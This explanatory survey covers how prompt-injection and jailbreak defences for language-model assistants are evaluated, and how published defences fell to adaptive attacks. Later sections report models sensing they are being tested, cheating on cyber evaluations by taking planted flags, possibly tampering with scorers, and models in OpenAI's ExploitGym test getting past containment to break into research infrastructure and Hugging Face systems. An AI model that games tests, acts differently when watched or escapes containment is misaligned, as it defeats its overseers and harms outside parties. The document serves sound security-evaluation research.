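There is no proof of security for the language model inside an email assistant, so a developer who adds a defence has to test whether it helps. The basic experiment is to attack the assistant, install the defence, and attack again. For about a decade, researchers have published encouraging results from experiments like this, but other researchers have then broken the same defences by attacking them with more effort.

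### The design of a defence experiment

A defence experiment needs an undefended version of the same system for comparison. The model version, the mailboxes, the users' requests, the attacker's goals and the judge all stay the same.

The attacker should know how the defence works and be free to design attacks against it. Security researchers trace this rule to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The attacker should also try equally hard against the undefended assistant, or the comparison will make the defence look worse than it is. People who attack one version will apply what they learned to the other, so testers should use separate teams or vary the order.

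An attack's success rate means little unless testers also state the attacker's budget, which is the number of attempts, or the amount of time or computing, allowed for each goal. Testers also have to measure how much the defence makes the assistant less useful, usually by counting how many ordinary tasks it still completes and how often it blocks a harmless message.

Suppose a developer tests a new filter for an AI assistant's incoming mail in 200 scenarios, each with a mailbox, a user's request and a document that an attacker wants. All the numbers in this example are invented. A program checks the assistant's outgoing commands and counts an attack as successful if they send the document to the attacker. In the static test, the attacker sends one fixed email per scenario. In the adaptive test, an attacker who has studied the filter may send up to 100 emails per scenario and stops at the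 first success.

| Invented results | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Static attack succeeds | 60 of 200 (30%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Adaptive attack succeeds | 180 of 200 (90%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Average emails sent per scenario, adaptive attack | 20 | 60 |
| Ordinary requests completed | 184 of 200 (92%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Harmless emails blocked | 0 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

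A developer who ran only the static test would report that the filter stops 14 of every 15 attacks, but it stops only one in six from the adaptive attacker. Against that attacker, the assistant still fails in three out of four scenarios with the filter on. The filter's benefit there is probably real, since with 200 scenarios in each condition the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 22 percentage points.

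The filter would also block three legitimate messages a day for a user who receives 100. If one incoming message in 100,000 is an attack, the filter will block about 3,000 harmless messages for every attack that arrives. The owner might still want the filter, but would need all five rows of the table to decide.

### Broken defences for image classifiers

Researchers learned to test defences this way from their mistakes with image classifiers. An attacker with access to a classifier's internals can use its gradients to calculate how to shift each pixel slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong label. Many papers in the 2010s proposed ways to prevent or detect such attacks.

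In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images and bypassed all ten. Each method relied on a statistical trace that altered images seemed to share. Carlini and Wagner's attack searched for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. It succeeded because the traces came from the way earlier attacks altered images, and a new attack could avoid leaving them.

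A year later, Carlini and Wagner joined Anish Athalye to study nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR had just accepted. Seven of them worked by disrupting the gradients, for example by adding random noise or a processing step that has no useful gradient. The standard attack failed because it needs gradients to find harmful images, although those images still existed. Athalye and his colleagues averaged over the noise, or replaced the processing step with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. They did not break the other two, which used adversarial training, in which developers generate fresh attacks throughout training and teach the model to resist them.

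By 2020 most researchers proposing new defences knew they should test them with adaptive attacks. Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke them all, although the designers had generally attempted such tests. No single method worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated because each had to be tuned to its defence.

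These results show that a defence's own authors were poor judges of its strength, even when they had tried to attack it. An author who wants a defence to succeed has little reason to keep adjusting a failing attack, and a badly chosen setting can make a good attack fail. The results don't show that every image defence fails, since the teams partly chose their targets.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein addressed that last problem in 2020 with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that leaves the user no settings to tune. They ran it on more than 50 published models. All but one were less accurate under attack than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack gave researchers a minimum test that anyone could run, with results they could compare. It couldn't replace an attack designed for a particular defence, and a defence could pass it by interfering with its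 four attacks.

### Why language models are harder to test

AutoAttack was possible because researchers had agreed on a precise problem. A typical version let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255 and counted any wrong label as a success. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is no longer this precise for language models. A jailbreak can be any text of any length, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Text also changes in whole words or parts of words, so gradients are much less useful for guiding attacks than they are with pixels. Human experts still found better attacks than automated methods did.

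Judging the results is harder too. Researchers often ask another language model whether an answer is harmful, but that judge may label every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, including useless ones. An attack that works on the target model may also work on the judge. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence uses the judge itself as its output filter. The defence would score perfectly because it would block every answer the judge would label as harmful. Measuring how much a defence reduces usefulness is also difficult when people use the product for everything from poetry to tax questions. Since companies update their models without notice, other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment a month later.

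Rando and colleagues also discuss opposing views. Some researchers think the problems look harder only because the field has moved from toy puzzles to real threats. Others point out that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that this may hold for average attacks but much less for the worst ones. For scientific progress, they recommend returning to narrow, formally defined problems, though they concede that even the pixel problem remains unsolved after a decade.

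### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations repeated the image studies on language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. They presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026.

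The defences were of four types:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective instruction that its developers had optimised against known jailbreaks.
- **Training.** The developers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained the model itself on examples of attacks.
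- **Filtering.** Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate model to flag suspicious text.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text stops a detector model from repeating a hidden key. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a different request, and treats a repeated action as a sign that the incoming text caused it.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. A gradient attacker uses the model's internals to choose which pieces of text to swap. A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that proposes attacks, receives a score for each, and updates its parameters to score higher. A search attacker keeps a pool of promising attacks and has a language model repeatedly rewrite them. The human attackers were contestants competing for prizes. The researchers chose the attackers they expected to work best against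 each defence, so success rates are not directly comparable between defences.

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than static ones. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, static attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while the search attacker succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, static attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time and adaptive attacks 96 percent. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded against Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case and against RPO in 98 percent. PIGuard did best among the filters, but attacks still succeeded against it 71 percent of the time. Attacks on MELON succeeded in 76 percent of cases when the attacker didn't know how it worked and in 95 percent when the attacker did.

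For seven of the defences, Nasr and colleagues also published results without the defence, so the two can be compared to see whether it helped at all. The tests used 80 attack tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, and the search attacker had up to 800 queries per task. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in the last column, for OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini.

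| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to success | Search attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
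| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

(Protect AI's success rates leave out some goals that the detector made impossible.)

On Gemini, the prompting defences gave almost no protection, though they also had almost no drawbacks. PIGuard stopped 29 percent of the search attacks, but with it the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Static tests were most misleading for MELON, which stopped every fixed attack but only 11 percent of the adaptive ones.

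The GPT-5 Mini results are more favourable to the defences than the paper's headline. Spotlighting cut the search attacker's success from 75 to 47 percent, a difference too large to be explained by chance with 80 tasks, and it didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. Static attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini even with no defence, so a static test on that model could not have shown whether any defence helped.

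The 1 percent success rate for static attacks is not due to Spotlighting alone. In the detailed results for the two prompting defences, it appears where the researchers added Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist such attacks. Without Spotlighting, static attacks succeeded against that model only 5 percent of the time.

Other groups have found the same pattern, with gaps of different sizes. Earlier in 2025, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences against indirect prompt injection, each more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest static attack on each of several defences with the strongest adaptive one. On one small open model, the average success rate was 21.7 percent for the static attacks and 41.8 percent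 for the adaptive ones.

### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 entrants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for an AI assistant to read and watched its reasoning and actions as it responded. They beat every challenge without being told whether a defence was running.

On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the contestants together succeeded in all 29 and the search attacker in 69 percent. This comparison somewhat favours the contestants, because hundreds of people made independent attempts while the search attacker had one run per scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search attacker.

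The contest also included pairs of challenges with and without a defence. With PromptGuard installed, a larger share of submissions succeeded on five of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3 to 23.8 percent. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest working attack on each challenge, so contestants who had found one kept submitting shorter versions, and each counted as another success. The share of successful submissions therefore depends partly on how long these contestants continued. Counting how many contestants ever succeeded, out of those who tried, would have come closer to a controlled comparison.

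### Learning from failed attempts

An adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts than a static one, so a higher success rate might come from the extra attempts alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separated the effect of adapting from the effect of trying more often. Its benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios, such as a reviewer who must not accept a weak paper and a coding assistant that must not reveal a previous user's password. One language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers every earlier attempt and reply, while the defender starts afresh each round.

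Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 battles in total. In the first round, attackers succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time, depending on the defender. By round 15, they had succeeded 7.9 percent of the time against Opus, 9.5 percent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 percent against Gemini. (The ICML abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3 to 19.0 percent.) Across all three defenders, the success rate rose from 5.1 percent at round 5 to 9.0 percent at round 10 and 11.4 percent at round 15, and it was still rising when the researchers stopped.

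They then took away the attacker's memory on three scenarios but still allowed it all 15 attempts. Attackers with a memory won 13 of 36 battles, and attackers without one won none. Learning from failure therefore mattered much more than the number of attempts, at least on these scenarios. Giving the defender a memory reduced the attacker's wins from 31 to 17 out of 54.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks word for word, which turns an adaptive attack into a static one. The replays worked 67 percent of the time against the model the attacks had originally beaten, but only 12 percent of the time against the other models. A test set made from attacks on last year's models would likewise make a new model or defence look safer than it is.

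The same paper contains a small defence experiment. The researchers added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. The attacker's success rate across six scenarios fell from 41 to 26 percent, and a small check on harmless requests found no loss of usefulness. An owner who saw only the average would miss large differences between scenarios. In two scenarios where the attacker faked authority, successes fell from 23 to zero, but the paragraph did not help protect secrets in the password scenario, where the attacker won 18 of 45 battles both with and without it.

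Even when a program judges attacks by fixed rules, researchers have to choose those rules. When Jain and colleagues also counted forbidden text that appeared inside a refusal or outside the expected field, the number of successful attacks in the 945 battles rose from 108 to 152.

### Defences that have held up

The most promising defences limit an assistant's actions from outside the model. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar systems, because in most of their tasks the untrusted text could not change the assistant's plan, so the attack was bound to fail. Most tests of such systems have used static attacks.

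One exception is *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), which tests Progent, a defence that checks each action against a list of permissions. The researchers had no part in building Progent, though their company, LaunchSafe, sells related tools. A language model writes and updates Progent's permissions, so they designed an adaptive attack to mislead that model. Without Progent, a standard attack succeeded 25.8 percent of the time. With Progent, the standard attack succeeded 4.2 percent of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6 percent. Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed while under attack from 45 to 27 percent, and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

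The 2.6 percent is less reassuring than it looks, because a competent adaptive attacker can always fall back on the standard attack and so should never do worse. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the instruction also made the assistant less likely to follow it. They tried only one attack template on one small model, and describe the result as a preliminary data point.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, using an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract a few planted secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But a program can look for a few planted secrets much more easily than it can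 decide which sentences in a mailbox are confidential.

Some defences may appear to work only because the attack used to test them did not. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a defence, tried a published method that learns to improve its attacks. Against most combinations of model and defence, the method never scored above zero, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as a success, since "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and it limits its claims to static attacks.

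A defence can also hold only until attackers improve. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's own models in November 2026, with the protections around the models switched off. Sixteen AI agents worked together on each attack and shared notes. Agents running on older Gemini models succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in almost none of 100 scenarios within 150 queries, while agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 percent within 150 queries and 34 percent within 320. The agents tried to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so the model may resist more often when an action looks dangerous.

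### How large a budget should the attacker have?

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. A system's owner could object that real criminals have limited time and money and often move on to an easier target. A defence that makes attacks ten times as expensive could prevent most of them, even if a determined laboratory can still break it.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers normally assume a strong attacker, so that a good result reflects the defence and not the weakness of the test. A defence can still rely on attackers having limited computing power, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computing power than anyone has, while a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours offers no comparable protection. Nasr and colleagues accept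 that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Their own numbers weaken the objection further. The median successful search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, the defence that took the most queries to beat. That is more than three times as many, but almost anyone can run 46 automated queries.

The objection is stronger for models that are already hard to attack. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. The single-attempt rate may matter most if the owner can detect and block an attacker after a few failures, but the hundred-attempt rate matters most if the attacker can keep trying.

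Several groups have proposed ways to report the attacker's effort together with the success rate. *TRACE* (2026) divides the attacker's average effort per goal by the success rate to get the effort per success, then compares that figure with and without the defence. In the invented filter experiment, one success takes 22 emails without the filter and 80 with it, so the attacker needs 3.6 times as many emails. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less weight to successes that took more steps. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many comparisons of jailbreak methods let each method keep its own budget, and proposes giving all of them the same number of calls to the target.

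In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than 75 percent of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. In July 2026, the cost was about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a minimum cost for those models. They used only static attacks, so an adaptive attacker might pay less.

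An attacker's access to the target may matter more than computing power. The search attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger sending email would not get. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, while an attacker who could query GPT-5 directly succeeded about 5 percent of the time. The owner of a private assistant who hides its replies from outsiders therefore has some protection. The maker of a public product has less, because an attacker can open an account and test attacks on it.

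## Standard test sets and attack success rates

Many of the defence experiments above ran on AgentDojo, a public test set, or benchmark, for AI agents. Researchers can run such a test easily, but they often make mistakes in the harder task of comparing attack success rates.

### How AgentDojo works

Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr and colleagues released AgentDojo in 2024. It simulates four environments: an office suite with mail and a calendar, a workplace chat, a bank account and a travel agency. Each environment has made-up data, tools the agent can use, a list of user tasks and a list of injected tasks. User tasks are ordinary requests, while injected tasks are things an attacker might want done. Each test case pairs one user task with one injected task.

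Suppose the user asks when Thursday's lunch is, and the attacker wants a security code from the mailbox. The attacker's text is in the calendar entry for the lunch, where the assistant can hardly avoid reading it. After the run, one short program checks whether the assistant gave the right time, and another checks the simulated outbox for a message to the attacker's address containing the code. Neither program needs to interpret what the assistant wrote about the attack.

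The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injected tasks. Pairing the office suite's 40 user tasks with its 6 injected tasks gave 240 test cases, and the four environments together had 629. Testers usually use the same attack wording around every injected task, so the 629 cases are not independent trials.

HarmBench, also from 2024, is a comparable test set for jailbreaks. It contains 510 harmful requests, and the paper introducing it compares 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. A jailbreak leaves no outbox to inspect, so a language model trained for the purpose classifies each answer as a successful or failed attack. This model can misclassify answers, a kind of error that AgentDojo mostly avoids.

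### What fixed sets are good for, and why they go stale

A developer can rerun a fixed set after every change to a model without paying experts, so it suits regression testing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document in which OpenAI reports its tests of the model, describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that the new model resists them. For another fixed set, OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreak prompts. Half came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, because otherwise Astra might have scored well only by learning to recognise one attacker's style.

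The attacker models wrote those prompts to beat earlier GPT models, which biases comparisons between old and new models. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models score badly partly for this reason. Jain and colleagues also showed, by replaying attacks, that they tend to work less well on models they weren't written for. A new model can therefore look much safer than its predecessor on such a set even if a fresh attack would beat both equally often.

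Fixed sets also become too easy. OpenAI has dropped two prompt injection tests that appeared in its earlier system cards because recent models get nearly everything right, so the tests can't rank them. The contents of a public set may also end up in training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a test of hacking ability. The company worried about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently.

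A January 2025 evaluation by the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and part of NIST, clearly shows how standard test sets go stale. The institute used AgentDojo to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Red-teamers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model using some of the user tasks, and tested them on held-out tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

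Both tests used the same model, so the difference came entirely from the attacks. AgentDojo was about seven months old at the time, and a company that had relied on its published attacks would have concluded that its agent resisted nearly nine in ten attempts. The institute also added injected tasks that AgentDojo lacked, such as running an attacker's program on the user's computer, because the average success rate on mild tasks is a poor guide to the rate on the most harmful ones.

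Testers can keep a test set's environments and tasks and replace its attacks, but the new scores then no longer measure the same thing as the old ones. Public contests are one source of new attacks. In a contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), attack success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent across 13 models.

### Repeated attempts

The institute also repeated each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. Some increase is inevitable, because a language model's output varies from run to run and the attacker needs only one success.

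If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then k attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, as in the rule of three. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

When k × p is well below 1, the result is close to k × p, so ten attempts carry about ten times the risk of one. The table applies the formula to some small rates.

| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
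|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt has a 0.2 percent chance of success, an attacker needs about 350 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who sends one email to each of 1,000 users of the same assistant gets 1,000 attempts, and no user sees anything unusual.

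Measured attack success rates usually rise more slowly over repeated attempts than they would if every attempt independently had the same chance of success. On that assumption, Claude Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate of 4.7 percent would rise to 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

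The formula fails here because p differs from one goal to another. A set of 100 attack goals can average a 1 percent success rate in different ways. If each goal has a 1 percent chance per attempt, about 63 will be achieved within 100 attempts. If one goal succeeds every time and the other 99 never do, the success rate will still be 1 percent after 100 attempts. Real sets lie between these extremes. In the CAISI evaluation, a uniform success rate of 57 percent per attempt would have made success within 25 attempts nearly certain. The observed rate after 25 attempts was 80 percent, which suggests that about a fifth of the attacks had little or no chance of succeeding, however often the testers repeated them.

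The formula, when applied to an average rate, gives an upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who merely repeats attacks, but an attacker who learns from failures can exceed it. The single-attempt rate alone doesn't show which case applies, so testers do better to publish the rate at several values of k.

### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack of a stated kind succeeds. Defining that probability requires a criterion for success, a distribution of the attacker's possible goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as how many attempts the attacker gets. Many studies publish a rate without stating all three, so readers have to guess what it estimates.

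The paper gives two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate be a sound estimate of its underlying probability.

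A well-known jailbreak study failed the first condition. On Meta's Llama 2, it reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established method called GCG. The researchers generated one answer per request for GCG but 392 for their own method, eight at each of 49 settings of the model's randomness, and scored only the most promising of the 392. At a success rate of 1 percent per answer, the formula above gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success in 392 answers. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but these two rates don't establish that.

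Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether repetition alone could produce harmful answers. They took 160 harmful requests from another study, added no jailbreak, and sampled 50 answers to each from the smallest Llama 2 chat model at a high randomness setting. At least one answer was judged harmful for 83 percent of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88 percent on that model, and most had stayed below 60 percent. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges, but it suggests that several elaborate methods did worse than repeating the same request 50 times.

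The study also used some requests that were hardly harmful, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that complying would clearly break the rules in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly allowed in two. The original study had reported a success rate above 80 percent in this category, but most of the successes it counted may have been a chatbot answering a reasonable question.

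Judges cause a subtler error. Suppose a judge correctly recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

t × α + f × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true attack success rate of α = 0.5. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on each system but makes different mistakes. On the first, it catches 90 percent of the successful attacks and counts 30 percent of the failed ones as successes, which gives a measured rate of 0.60. On the second, those figures are 76 percent and 16 percent, which gives a measured rate of 0.46, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is safer.

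Something similar has happened with real models. One research team noticed that its judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. If testers know t and f for each model, they can solve the equation for α, the true rate, but few measure the judge's errors separately for each model.

False alarms inflate the measured success rate most, proportionally, when real successes are rare. If an attack works 0.2 percent of the time and the judge counts 1 percent of failed attempts as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.2 percent, six times too high. Judge errors can also obscure comparisons on small tests. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes a 25-case jailbreak test with an automatic judge that was right 92 percent of the time. Such a judge gets an average of two cases wrong per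 run, so a gap of one or two cases between models may not reflect a real difference. The paper recommends running the whole test several times, which averages out the model's randomness but not the judge's consistent mistakes.

Chouldechova and colleagues regard the first condition as essential, because more data can't fix a comparison between two different quantities. Small measurement errors matter less if the difference between the rates is large. A red team that only wants to show that an attack is possible doesn't need to meet either condition.

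### Current figures

The table gives recent scores and how each was counted, because scores published in 2024 are for models that few people still use. Most of the tests come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack contests and builds test sets from the results.

| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | At least one success in 1 attempt / in 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
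| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect injection test | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Gray Swan, jailbreaks for chemical / biological weapons | Success within one attempt | 1.4% / 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | Same | Same | 2.3% / 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (November 2026) | Same | Same | 5.7% / 6.2% |

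The Claude figures come from Anthropic's system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra figures are OpenAI's, and the November results are from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test the card reports.

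Astra's reported attack success rates for indirect prompt injection include both 0.21 percent and 8.5 percent, so people can cite whichever figure suits them. Part of the gap comes from how successes are counted, since 15 independent attempts at 0.21 percent each would give about a 3 percent chance of at least one success. The rest presumably comes from differences in the attacks, as Gray Swan used 1,810 selected from its contests.

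On the Gray Swan test, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts for Opus 5, and OpenAI reported 8.5 percent for Astra. These figures may not be directly comparable. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic reported 20.0 percent and OpenAI 27.0 percent on what appears to be the same test, so the two runs must have differed in some way, perhaps in the selection of attacks or in the safeguards that were switched on. This discrepancy is too small to explain a fourfold gap, so Opus 5 probably did resist these attacks better than Astra, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

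AI companies often don't use a shared test. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026 and found that the companies reported prompt injection results on different tests or in different kinds of document. Anthropic uses its own set of 129 browser scenarios. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of them. If the scenarios count as 129 independent trials, that result is still consistent with a failure rate of about 2.3 percent.

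Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting them for the kind of fault that Chouldechova and colleagues found by reading a public set.

A particular company's chance of losing data depends on these rates, but also on how many attackers there are, what they try, and what the surrounding software lets the model do. The rates alone therefore don't measure that chance, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out about OpenAI's earlier results.

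### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the model responds to a test email as it would to a real one. Recent models often detect artificial situations. Anthropic said in November 2026 that outputs from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 included suspicions of being tested more often than those from other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The finding also matters for users of the public Fable 5.2, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable.

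A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and this affected a real choice. It found strong evidence of this in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The audit tested general conduct rather than resistance to attack. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, reports these figures and criticises the system card for giving almost no information about which way the behaviour changed, or by how much.

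Obvious signs of a test can bias the measured attack success rate in either direction. A model that detects them may behave more cautiously than it otherwise would, making the rate too low. It may also treat the simulation as unreal and do things it would otherwise refuse, making the rate too high. Testers could estimate the effect by running matched pairs of cases, one with obvious signs of a test (such as a bank called Example Bank) and one without. A difference in success rates would show at least the direction of the bias.

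### Models that cheat

A model can also get a good score without doing what the test is meant to measure. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In these tests, a model typically has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. If the model finds the flag by a shortcut, the score doesn't measure its hacking ability, and testers who look only at the score won't notice.

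Models differ widely in how often they cheat. On Gray Swan's test of 25 ordinary tasks that offer a chance to cheat, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

To test whether models cheat on hard hacking problems, OpenAI took some of the most difficult problems in a set called ExploitGym and planted a second flag in the infrastructure that runs the test, where no honest solver would look. At the highest effort level, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt on the planted flag in 55.4 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3 percent of runs. OpenAI adds that Astra's result covers only two planted targets and doesn't show that it would respect every boundary elsewhere.

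AI agents now carry out many red-team attacks, and an agent could cheat by tampering with the scoring program so that it records a break-in that never happened. Testers therefore need to check both whether an attack succeeded and how.

### Keeping a test contained

OpenAI made its planted-flag test after one of its evaluations led to an attack on another company, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms. In July 2026, models working on ExploitGym got past the controls separating them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this.

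The agents were looking for answers to the test. Of its 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents had already got the right flag by cheating. They carried on because the published version of ExploitGym also checks how the solver obtained the flag. OpenAI's internal version didn't check this, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

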